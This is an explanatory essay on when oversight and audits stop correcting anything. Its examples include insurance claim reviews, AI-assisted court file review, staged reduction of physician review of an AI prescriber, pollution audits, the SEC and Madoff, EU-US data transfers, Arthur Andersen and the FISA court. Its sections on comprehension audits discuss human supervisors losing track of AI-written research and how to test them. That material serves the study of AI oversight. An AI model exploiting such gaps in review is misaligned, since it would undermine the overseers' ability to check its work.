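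Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her. She took a long leave and retired in 2022. Cigna called her a "disgruntled former employee" and said it expected thorough reviews and did not tie pay to speed. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because denials take longer. Another former medical director said denials were faster, because nurses supplied ready-made wording for them. Either way, a doctor who stopped to correct a nurse's mistake fell behind and received no credit for the correction in her score.

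### Policies that depend on a human reviewer

Governments have made human review a standard safeguard for algorithmic decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. An agency can avoid such a restriction by having an employee click a button. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The stricter policies called for reviewers who could understand the algorithm, disagree with it and weigh other evidence, but none precisely defined meaningful review.

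Green concluded that most of the research at the time showed people overseeing algorithms badly. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

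Part of the difficulty is that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Courts have struggled with this too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence although the judge had seen a risk score, reasoning that the sentence would have been the same without it. Green observed that a score has no use if it is not allowed to change any sentence. He proposed requiring an agency to publish evidence that its staff can oversee a particular algorithm, and to win public approval, before adopting it.

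### Can reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

Green's evidence predates today's language models, and much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reviewers cannot look up the right answer to a prediction, but when they check a court file, the answer is usually in the documents.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies requests for default judgment in Los Angeles debt cases. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors, few of whom respond, and then ask the court for a default judgment. Court attorneys have an average of four minutes to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students working from detailed guidelines took 14.1 minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, the students found six with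 defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Spending four minutes on each takes 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job, while spending 14.1 minutes on each takes 7,050 hours, or about three and a half jobs. Experienced attorneys might need less time than students, so two or three more of them could probably cover the extra hours.

Worledge and colleagues then tested whether AI could help. Their assistant, built on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1, recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the passages that support it. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and asked each to review 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. On average, students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took about a quarter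 less time.

| What the defect should lead to | Defective cases | Rejected, unaided | Rejected, with AI | Sound cases accepted, unaided | Sound cases accepted, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| A smaller sum | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| A corrected filing | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

With so few defective cases, some of these differences are fragile. The rise from 73% to 82%, for instance, comes from a single case. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students had avoided. Both groups missed half of the six cases with a gap in the chain of companies that had owned the debt.

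The unaided students did far better than the court, rejecting eight of the 11 worst cases, so time, fresh training and a checklist may matter more than AI. The students also risked nothing by rejecting a case, so the experiment met all the conditions of a real approval fairly well. It shows that AI can improve a review that already meets them, but an attorney with four minutes might use the same recommendations instead of opening the file. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence on reviewers under ordinary working pressure.

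### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who cannot realistically refuse may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the control-room staff took much of the blame. A light on their panel had seemed to show that a valve was shut, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and the valve was stuck open.

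Green describes a later case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The chief said on television that facial recognition had not failed, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

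An organisation has a reason to keep a reviewer who corrects almost nothing, because the reviewer can take the blame for its decisions. Van Terheyden's denial letter from Cigna carried the name of a doctor who had rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. The vague wording made him suspect that she had taken little care over his case, but Cigna's list had picked out the claim for denial. Blaming the signer also makes the same problem more likely to recur if the organisation disciplines or retrains one person and leaves the workload and software unchanged.

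### Loosening review in stages

Reviewing every case becomes impractical as the number of cases grows, so an organisation may start with full review and then relax it. Suppose an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made, and from then on reviews only a weekly sample.

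The time condition is easy to meet at first, since 100 prescriptions at five minutes each take a little over eight hours. But the purpose of the review changes when sampling replaces approval in advance, which can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. Sampling protects hardly any individual patients, but it can show that the system has started to go wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. Losing most of the individual protection is more acceptable for a skin cream than it would be for a heart drug.

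A clean record in the first stage would be only modest evidence of safety. If 2% of the prescriptions were wrong, there would be an 87% chance of at least one wrong prescription among the first 100 patients. If the physician recognised only half of the wrong ones, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%. For an error that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of a case among 500 patients would be only about 39%.

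A physician who approved everything unread would also produce a clean record. To distinguish careful review from automatic approval, the programme's managers could insert a few prescriptions they knew to be wrong, or have a second physician decide some of the same cases without seeing the AI's choice. The refusal rate is a weaker sign, because a good system gives few reasons to refuse. What happens after a refusal also matters, for instance whether a serious error leads the programme to require advance approval again. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends recording who can scrutinise a system and what triggers action, and points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. A weekly sample that left out unusual cases would miss the ones where mistakes are most likely.

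### AI research that its supervisors no longer follow

A physician knows what a correct acne prescription looks like, but the companies that build AI are losing the equivalent ability to judge their own research, because AI now writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects signs that supervisors are falling behind. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the output. The person can do this without understanding the output. Relying on AI may also erode the skills needed to check its work. In randomised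 experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood the concepts less well and became worse at reading and debugging code.

Bodkin and colleagues also measured human review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of accepted changes where the researchers detected no AI use, the same share as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate, and to 36% for changes made with AI. A count of completed reviews would not have shown this decline. Nearly three times as much code with a little under half as many comments per line implies slightly more comments in total, so the reviewers had not necessarily grown lazier. Comments are an imperfect measure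 of attention, and public projects may differ from work inside the companies.

#### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the approvers. An outside auditor with long-term access to the company would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. After studying it, the auditor would call in the people responsible at short notice for an oral exam of about 90 minutes. They could use software to find and display the work, but not to produce answers. Somebody on the team would have to explain the work's design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions, and show a reasonable grasp of the results. The team would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. The auditor would grade what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it had learned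 since.

A failure would halt the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team showed that it had closed the gap. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would normally stay in place during the appeal.

Auditors could examine only a small share of the work, so the proposal relies on sampling. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

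1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if it is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits would therefore catch a widespread loss of understanding quickly but could easily miss one badly understood component.

#### Objections

A company might prefer to let AI check AI, which scales better than examining people. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a useful addition, but not as a replacement until someone can make a strong case that it is safe. They expect some teams to cram for the examination, so the notice is short and the auditors ask follow-up questions. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues propose an outside body to oversee the auditors and, in the strongest version, a legal mandate under which the company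 does not choose its auditor. That would also help against competitive pressure to weaken the audits.

The proposal could also create a new moral crumple zone by blaming engineers for failing to keep up with the volume of code their managers demanded. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the team is responsible as a group, that the remedy falls on the organisation, and that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. This arrangement is better than Day's, whose careful checking counted against her. It may be hard to sustain, since everyone in the company would know which team had held up a release.

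An audit tests what a team knows, so a team that understands a flaw may still approve the work to meet a deadline. But the threat of a halted release would give managers a reason to allow time for reading the code, because skipping it could lose them more time than it saved.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits with no binding consequences, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting the initial set-up. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was unable to detect gaps. Examining a few engineers on code they had never seen would help to settle this, because if they passed, the audit could not be relied on to detect a lack of understanding.

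## What empty oversight does to trust in the regime

People who rely on an approval seldom see how the approver reached it. A bank that lends to an audited factory may know only that the factory passed. As with the nursing-home charts, the bank learns little from a pass if most factories that break the rules also pass, and in most industries nobody knows how many do. Researchers in Gujarat, India, could estimate this because they measured pollution again soon after the auditors reported it.

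### The value of a pass

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who report each plant's emissions to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these reports with back-checks, which are second, independent measurements, as part of an experiment on auditors' incentives. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, the fine solids in smoke, while the back-checks showed that 59% did.

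The auditors must have passed many violators, but the two percentages don't fix the exact number. It is lowest if every plant within the limit passed, so that all the failures were real violators. For every 100 plants, that assumption gives:

| | Over the limit | Within the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 52 | 41 | 93 |
| Failed | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

By Bayes' rule,

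P(over | pass) = P(pass | over) × P(over) / P(pass) = (52/59 × 0.59) / 0.93 ≈ 0.56

At best, a pass lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to about 56%. If all seven failed plants had been within the limit, 59 of the 93 plants that passed would have been over it, and a pass would have raised the chance to 63%.

A failed audit was more informative than a pass. On the assumption in the table, the pollution board could have acted against all seven failed plants without punishing a compliant one, though it would have missed 52 of the 59 violators. The audits were less accurate for particulates than for pollutants overall. Across all the pollutants in the comparison, about 44% of the back-check readings were over the limit, while auditors reported about 16% over it. By the same calculation, a pass lowers the chance of a violation from 44% to 34%, which is still a small reduction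 for an audit. The researchers did not choose these plants entirely at random, so the figures are only approximate for the region as a whole.

A nearly worthless pass does the most harm to people who know too little about the check to doubt it. Before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings, and the board mostly reviewed the results as a formality. But a lender from another city who took the reports at face value would have thought a passing plant was clean, when it was more likely than not to be over the limit.

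### Madoff's clean record

Many people who invested with the New York financier Bernard Madoff were in the lender's position. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones, until he confessed in December 2008. Prosecutors put his clients' losses at nearly $65 billion, according to The Washington Times (2009), though that total includes profits he had invented.

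The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received detailed complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations of Bernard Madoff's firm, but never a thorough and competent one, according to inspector general findings quoted in Corporate Law and Governance (2009). With proper follow-up, the SEC could have uncovered the fraud at any time from June 1992. The abstract of the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) reports no evidence that improper connections with Madoff or his family had influenced the work. Corruption would have been an easier explanation, and investors might have found it less alarming than incompetence.

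The examinations did harm because investors knew about them. Many felt "reassured" that their money was safe, according to Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures*, a commentary on the findings. Investors might otherwise have asked for proof that Madoff's trades took place, but knowing that federal examiners had visited several times gave them a reason not to.

Repeated clean results are especially persuasive, but they should count for much less when the checks share a weakness. Suppose that an investor sees a 10% chance that a fund is a fraud and expects any one check to miss a fraud half the time. If five checks find nothing and their mistakes are independent, the chance of fraud falls to

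(0.1 × 0.5⁵) / (0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

If all five checks succeed or fail together, five clean results provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still about 5%. These figures are invented, but the SEC's inquiries may well have shared a weakness. Rational Walk describes staff who accepted Madoff's explanations as plausible even when his answers were evasive or contradictory. A second team asking him the same questions would have added little.

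Madoff's investors had other reasons to trust him, including his standing on Wall Street and his steady reported returns. Nobody knows how much less they would have invested if the SEC had never examined him.

### A European decision that depends on American oversight

Governments also rely on approvals from bodies they do not control. European Union law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries unless the European Commission decides that a country's protection is adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's own. The EU's highest court struck down two data-transfer arrangements with the United States because of concerns about surveillance. The Commission adopted a third, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on July 10, 2023. The framework had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data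 Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

The Commission based its decision partly on the independence of US oversight bodies. The decision describes the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices the participating companies, as an independent authority whose commissioners the president may remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

On surveillance, the Commission relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the US watchdog that lost its quorum in January 2025. The US attorney general must consult the board when appointing judges to the Data Protection Review Court, which hears appeals on Europeans' complaints about US intelligence agencies. The board is also supposed to review the complaints system every year, checking whether the reviewers have had full access to information and whether the agencies have obeyed their rulings. The results feed into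 the Commission's own periodic review.

Europeans need that outside review because they cannot judge the system from their own cases. To protect secrets, every complainant whose case the court has reviewed receives the same answer, that the court either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy. Complainants learn that a review took place, but not whether an agency broke the rules. Without a quorum, the privacy board cannot issue its yearly assessment in its own name.

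#### The Latombe judgment

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025, when the privacy board had been down to one member for seven months. Among other things, the court found that the board acts independently of the executive when the attorney general consults it about judges, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

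The judges could make this finding because they assessed the situation as it stood in 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision. EU Law Analysis (2025) objected that the EU's highest court had previously assessed such decisions on the facts at the time of the appeal. Judging an official's decision by the facts available when it was made is reasonable, but a company sending data today needs to know whether the protection currently exists. The General Court left that question to the Commission, noting that the Commission could amend or repeal the decision if US protections weakened (Agence Europe, *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*).

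#### The argument over *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. The Vienna privacy group noyb, whose chair Max Schrems had brought the cases that ended the two earlier EU-US data transfer arrangements, wrote to the European Commission the next day. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argued that EU treaties require an independent supervisor, that the US constitution now forbids one, and that no other US body could replace the FTC. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court has the same problem, because if Congress cannot create an independent body within the executive, neither can a president's order, which any later president can revoke.

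Christakis, Propp and Swire, three legal scholars who helped develop the idea behind the review court, disagree in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They point out that the ruling limits what Congress may impose on a president, whereas the attorney general's own regulation protects the review court's judges and binds the executive while it is in force. The Supreme Court also expressly left open whether judges outside the ordinary federal courts may have secure tenure, and it kept earlier rulings that allow such protection for lower-ranking officers. The scholars take no position on whether the FTC is still independent enough for EU law.

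Christakis and colleagues' argument about the review court follows the ruling more closely than noyb's does. But noyb is right that the protection lasts only as long as the executive keeps its own rules. Christakis and colleagues answer that the attorney general could repeal the regulation only through a public, reasoned procedure, so Europe would have warning. The Commission's decision also allows immediate suspension if a change to the order or the regulation undermines protection. These safeguards would work against an open repeal, but they would do less if officials left the rules in place and quietly ignored them. The privacy board's yearly review was supposed to detect that kind of noncompliance.

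Schrems also wrote that the ruling ended the legal basis for the privacy board's independence. The board already had little independence in practice, because an appeals court had let the president keep its fired members out of office.

#### The reply and the appeal

A month later, Europe's data protection authorities raised the matter through their joint body, the European Data Protection Board. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the decision, and noted that the Commission had explicitly relied on the limits to removing FTC commissioners. BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* argues that a fresh assessment could put the framework on firmer ground. A fresh assessment could do that only if the Commission is willing to reach a negative conclusion.

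Officials from both sides replied at a conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said that the ruling had no practical impact and that the FTC remained "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. He added that complaints go through several other stages before reaching the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said its assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

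Greenstein's answer shows that the FTC has kept its powers, but the dispute is about its independence. EU law requires an independent supervisor partly because a government may not want a particular company investigated, and a president can put more pressure on commissioners he can fire. Klingvall described the scope of the ruling correctly, but the privacy board, which belongs to the government-access side, had lost its quorum 17 months earlier.

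Latombe's appeal was still pending that month. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Latombe disputes the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, and argues that the law did not properly establish the court. He also objects that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, and that the president can secretly update the permitted purposes. None of them concerns the FTC, so the *Slaughter* question might stay open even if Latombe loses on all four. In August Schrems said his team was drafting a challenge that would raise that question, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

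Companies may lawfully send data under the framework until a court annuls the decision or the Commission repeals it, regardless of the condition of the US bodies. They can therefore use it without believing in the oversight behind it. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, the lawyers Zivkovic, Aleksiev and Holmstrand (2026) advised participants to consider reviewing their fallback arrangements. The usual fallback is standard contract clauses, which most EU-US transfers already use. Christakis and colleagues note that these clauses would survive a judgment against the FTC's role, but a judgment against the surveillance safeguards would threaten them too.

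### Private doubt and public confidence

A company that renews its place in the framework while preparing for the framework to collapse still counts as a participant, and its doubts stay hidden. If many companies do this, the number of participants is a poor measure of confidence. The economist Timur Kuran described a more dangerous form of this concealment in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argued that people who dislike their government hide their wish for change while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support after a slight rise in visible opposition.

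The theory can be applied to an inspectorate with a small example. Suppose that ten officials all privately think its certificates are worthless. Each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have spoken, and Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls the ordered list of such numbers a threshold sequence. Let the sequence be:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first official speaks out regardless of the others. The next two are each waiting for two critics, but there is only one, so nobody else speaks. Now suppose that one of those two has a bad week and becomes willing to speak after a single colleague:

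0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The second official joins the first, which is enough for the third to join, and so on until all ten have spoken out. Nobody's opinion of the certificates has changed, and only one person has become slightly bolder. Before that person did, a reporter who asked the officials on the record would have found nine out of ten defending the system.

Because outsiders cannot see the thresholds, Kuran's theory can explain in hindsight both a sudden collapse and a long calm, but it can seldom predict either. Gujarat's audits show that private disbelief need not end in collapse. The plants publicly asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits because the pollution board did not follow up on the reports. They lost, and the audits continued. The same court had created the scheme in 1996, so the scheme could survive open disbelief as long as the court upheld it.

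In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak doubted that people who take part in empty rituals are always hiding something. He studied the last Soviet generation, to whom the collapse of the state seemed both completely unexpected and completely unsurprising. He drew on Austin's idea that words can perform an act instead of describing the world. At official meetings, people raised their hands for resolutions whose content hardly mattered to them. The vote marked them as normal members of the group, which left them free to pursue work, friendships and interests they valued. Kormina, reviewing the Russian edition, writes that Yurchak presents the Soviet person as neither a voiceless victim nor a hypocrite.

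Kuran and Yurchak would expect different answers from an anonymous survey of inspectors. If Kuran is right, many inspectors already think the certificates are worthless and will say so once it is safe. On Yurchak's account, many may have no settled opinion, because signing the form was never a statement of belief. A scandal would then make people ask for the first time whether the certificates were true. The Gujarat interviews fit Kuran's account better, because all three groups readily told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. But these people dealt with the audits every year and had money at stake, so they had more reason to form an opinion about them than most Soviet citizens had about a resolution.

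### What Andersen's failure cost its other clients

Share prices can show whether a public failure destroys trust, because investors show their doubts by selling. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited Enron, the US energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Autore, Billingsley and Schneller (2009), in *Information uncertainty and auditor reputation*, identify two turning points. On January 10, 2002, Andersen announced that it had shredded documents from the Enron audit, and on March 14 prosecutors indicted the firm, which ensured its collapse. If investors had stopped trusting Andersen's work, shares in its other clients should have fallen.

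Researchers usually test this with an event study, which compares each share's return with the return expected from general market movements:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found negative returns for Andersen's other clients in the three days after the firm announced that it had shredded documents. They concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of the quality of its audits. The clients' market value fell by 2%, or $37.1 million, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). The dollar figure must be an average per client, because it implies a company worth about $1.9 billion. Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost 4%.

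Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) offered another explanation in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*. Oil prices dropped sharply at the time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other large auditors. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of Andersen's clients and 10% of its rivals' clients were energy companies, and that energy shares fell 8% while other shares stayed level. Andersen's clients would then fall by 1.6% on average and its rivals' clients by 0.8%, even if no investor considered who audited them. An oil shock can therefore look like a loss of reputation. The Houston result is especially open to this objection because Houston is a centre of the oil industry.

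The challenge means that the January fall is weak evidence that Andersen's reputation collapsed, though it does not prove that the reputation survived. Even taken at face value, a 2% fall is modest for companies whose auditor had just admitted destroying evidence. Investors may have had other information about these companies, or thought that the trouble was confined to the Enron team.

Part of any fall might also reflect inconvenience rather than distrust. A client that expects to lose its auditor has to find another, and the new firm has to learn the business. Because switching is inconvenient, a client may also stay with an auditor it does not trust. Skinner and Srinivasan, in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, note that companies must weigh the costs of switching against the benefits.

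Comparing Andersen's clients with its rivals' clients can detect a loss of trust in one firm, but not in auditing as a whole. If Enron had made investors doubt all auditors equally, both groups would have fallen by the same amount and the difference would have been zero. Public companies also could not show distrust by giving up audits, because the law required them. Congress responded to the scandals by placing these companies' auditors under a new oversight body, so the failure led to more checking.

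### Measuring trust separately from use

Measuring false assurance directly requires two figures for the same set of approvals, the share that are wrong and the share that those who rely on the approvals believe are wrong. Duflo and colleagues' back-checks come close to providing the first figure for Gujarat. For the second, there is only the general opinion of insiders, with no estimate from lenders, customers or people living near a plant.

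Such a study could ask lenders how likely a plant with a clean audit is to exceed the limit. It could then show a random half of them the back-check results and ask again about the auditor, the audit scheme and the pollution board. Lenders might blame one auditor and trust the rest, or lose faith in the whole system. They might also keep asking for the audit because their head office requires one in every loan file.

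## Testing whether oversight still works, and restoring it

An oversight body checking whether it still corrects anything usually starts with its own files. They show how many of its recommendations were carried out, how many problems came back, what the corrective actions changed and how often reviewers refused approval. All of these figures can look good when oversight corrects nothing, and some look bad when it is working. Measuring the conduct being overseen is slower and costs more, but researchers in Gujarat did it twice.

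### Recommendations carried out

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It cannot order agencies to act, so its influence depends on agencies accepting its recommendations or Congress imposing them. GAO tracks each recommendation, and for years it reported that agencies carried out roughly three-quarters of them within four years. The share is higher in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where GAO says agencies have implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 recommendations it has made since 2010.

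The length of the follow-up period affects the rate. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* notes that the office switched to a five-year rate that year. If agencies completed 72 of every 100 recommendations within four years and another five in the fifth, the switch would raise the published rate from 72% to 77% even though no agency had become quicker. A longer period is reasonable because some recommendations need new legislation or computer systems, but the new figures cannot be compared with the old ones.

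The difficulty of the recommendations matters more. Suppose an auditor makes 60 easy recommendations and 40 hard ones, and agencies carry out 57 of the easy ones (95%) and 16 of the hard ones (40%), or 73% overall. If the auditor stops making half of the hard recommendations and agencies carry out the same share of each kind, the overall rate rises to 81% (65 of 80), but agencies make eight fewer changes.

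In GAO's totals, recommendations and results are only loosely connected within a single year. The 2026 figures come from a summary GAO published in November.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and other products | 671 | 663 |
| New recommendations | 1,833 | 1,173 |
| Improvements in government operations | 1,295 | 1,296 |

New recommendations fell by 36% while improvements stayed level, probably because many of the improvements recorded in one year follow from recommendations made in earlier years. If the drop reduces GAO's influence, the effect may not appear in these totals for several years.

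An overall rate also gives a minor change to a form the same weight as a reform worth billions. GAO therefore marks some open recommendations as priorities. The State Department had 13 of these in April 2025 and had implemented six by September 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Six out of 13 isn't directly comparable with 84%, because the priority list leaves out everything the department had already fixed when GAO drew it up.

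Agencies may also choose the changes that are easiest to make. GAO made six recommendations about the goals that the White House budget office sets for multiple agencies. It reported that by July 2025 only two had been carried out, both on transparent reporting of progress. The four still outstanding would help make the goals timely, extend them to required areas such as information technology, and define them clearly enough to assess whether agencies had met them.

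A count of open recommendations can rise when GAO finds more to criticise, even if agencies are working faster. The trade site FedManager reported in 2026 that 610 recommendations from GAO's annual reports on duplication and waste were still open, including 97 new ones. The count can also fall without any correction, because GAO can close recommendations that nobody has implemented.

Even a recommendation that an agency carries out in full may have had no effect, if the agency would have done the same anyway. GAO says its work contributed to a 2025 law that limits the taxes states may levy on health care providers to finance their share of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Congressional Budget Office expects the limits to save $191 billion over ten years. Legislators looking for savings had their own reasons to pass the limits, so it is hard to tell how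 much of that sum is due to GAO's work.

### Problems that come back

A finding that returns every year seems to show that nobody acted on it. *Why safety audits fail*, an article in the trade magazine HSM, describes expensively bound audit reports with empty columns for responsibilities and deadlines. One of its examples is the Piper Alpha oil platform, where an audit had warned about leaving the fire pumps on manual control. When the platform exploded five years later, the pumps were on manual and the crew could not reach the controls to start them.

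HSM's other example is weaker. A New Jersey commuter train crashed in September 2016, killing one person. A federal audit had already called for working fire extinguishers and emergency tools on board, and they were still missing when the train crashed. This shows that the railway had ignored the audit, but the missing equipment could not have caused the crash.

A low number of repeat findings is harder to interpret, because auditors may not have checked again or may have been told not to repeat themselves. NHS England, which runs the English health service, barred the national clinical audits it funds from repeating earlier recommendations, according to a *Sunday Times* investigation that Burch describes in *The Spectator*. Under that rule, the number of repeated recommendations would be zero even if hospitals had ignored the earlier ones.

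The measure improves if the auditors divide the number of problems that persist by the number they rechecked. Suppose an inspectorate finds 100 faults, rechecks 40 and finds that ten persist. The repeat rate is 25%. Dividing by all 100 would give 10%, which treats the 60 unchecked faults as fixed. The inspectorate should also choose the 40 at random, since a firm that chooses them will offer the ones it has repaired.

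### What corrective actions change

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae sorted several hundred corrective actions from workplace safety audits by what each would change. Most dealt with documents and the safety management system, and few would have changed the work or equipment in a way that reduced a serious danger. The results suggest a problem related to probative blindness, a concept Rae had earlier helped to define, in which an audit finds faults and the firm fixes them, but they are not the faults that could kill someone.

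Bateman, of the New Zealand safety magazine *Safeguard*, summarised the conclusion by saying that audits provide comfort more than they identify serious problems. A firm whose audits work this way can still score perfectly on the previous two measures. For example, if an auditor asks for a revision date on every procedure, the firm can add the dates within a week, and the finding will never recur.

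Classifying actions this way requires judgement. Correcting a document can save lives if it gives nurses the wrong dose, while a new guard rail may protect nobody. Firms may also repair the worst hazards through maintenance or incident reports as soon as somebody notices them, so those hazards never reach an audit. A list of trivial audit actions therefore cannot alone show that the site is dangerous, but it is good evidence that the audit contributes little. The classification also takes almost no effort, because the auditor already has the list.

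### The surveillance court's approval rate

People often judge a reviewer by how seldom the answer is no. But a refusal rate combines the quality of the applications with the quality of the review. If reviewers never refuse a sound application,

refusal rate = P(application is bad) × P(refusal, given a bad application)

A 1% rejection rate could mean that 2% of applications are bad and the reviewer rejects half of them, or that half are bad and the reviewer rejects one in 50 of those.

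The best-known dispute over such a rate concerns the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its judges decide in secret whether the US government may surveil particular people suspected of working for foreign powers, and they normally hear only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 the court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03%. After Edward Snowden leaked details of US surveillance in 2013, critics cited this record as proof that the court was a rubber stamp.

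Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, replied in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government normally sends a proposed application about a week before the final one. The court's lawyers examine it and raise questions, and the judge may signal that it will fail. The government can then add information, accept limits or withdraw it. The published statistics counted only final applications, so they left out most of the times the court had said no. The court's staff recorded every case for three months in 2013 and found that 24.4% had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions.

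A 2015 law required the federal courts to publish fuller statistics, which include modified applications. The figures for 2017 were:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 1,147 | 71% |
| Modified | 391 | 24% |
| Denied in part | 50 | 3% |
| Denied in full | 26 | 2% |

These numbers refute the claim that the judges sign whatever they receive, but they don't measure the quality of the review. A modification can be anything from a rewritten case to a shorter time limit, and an agency that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs.

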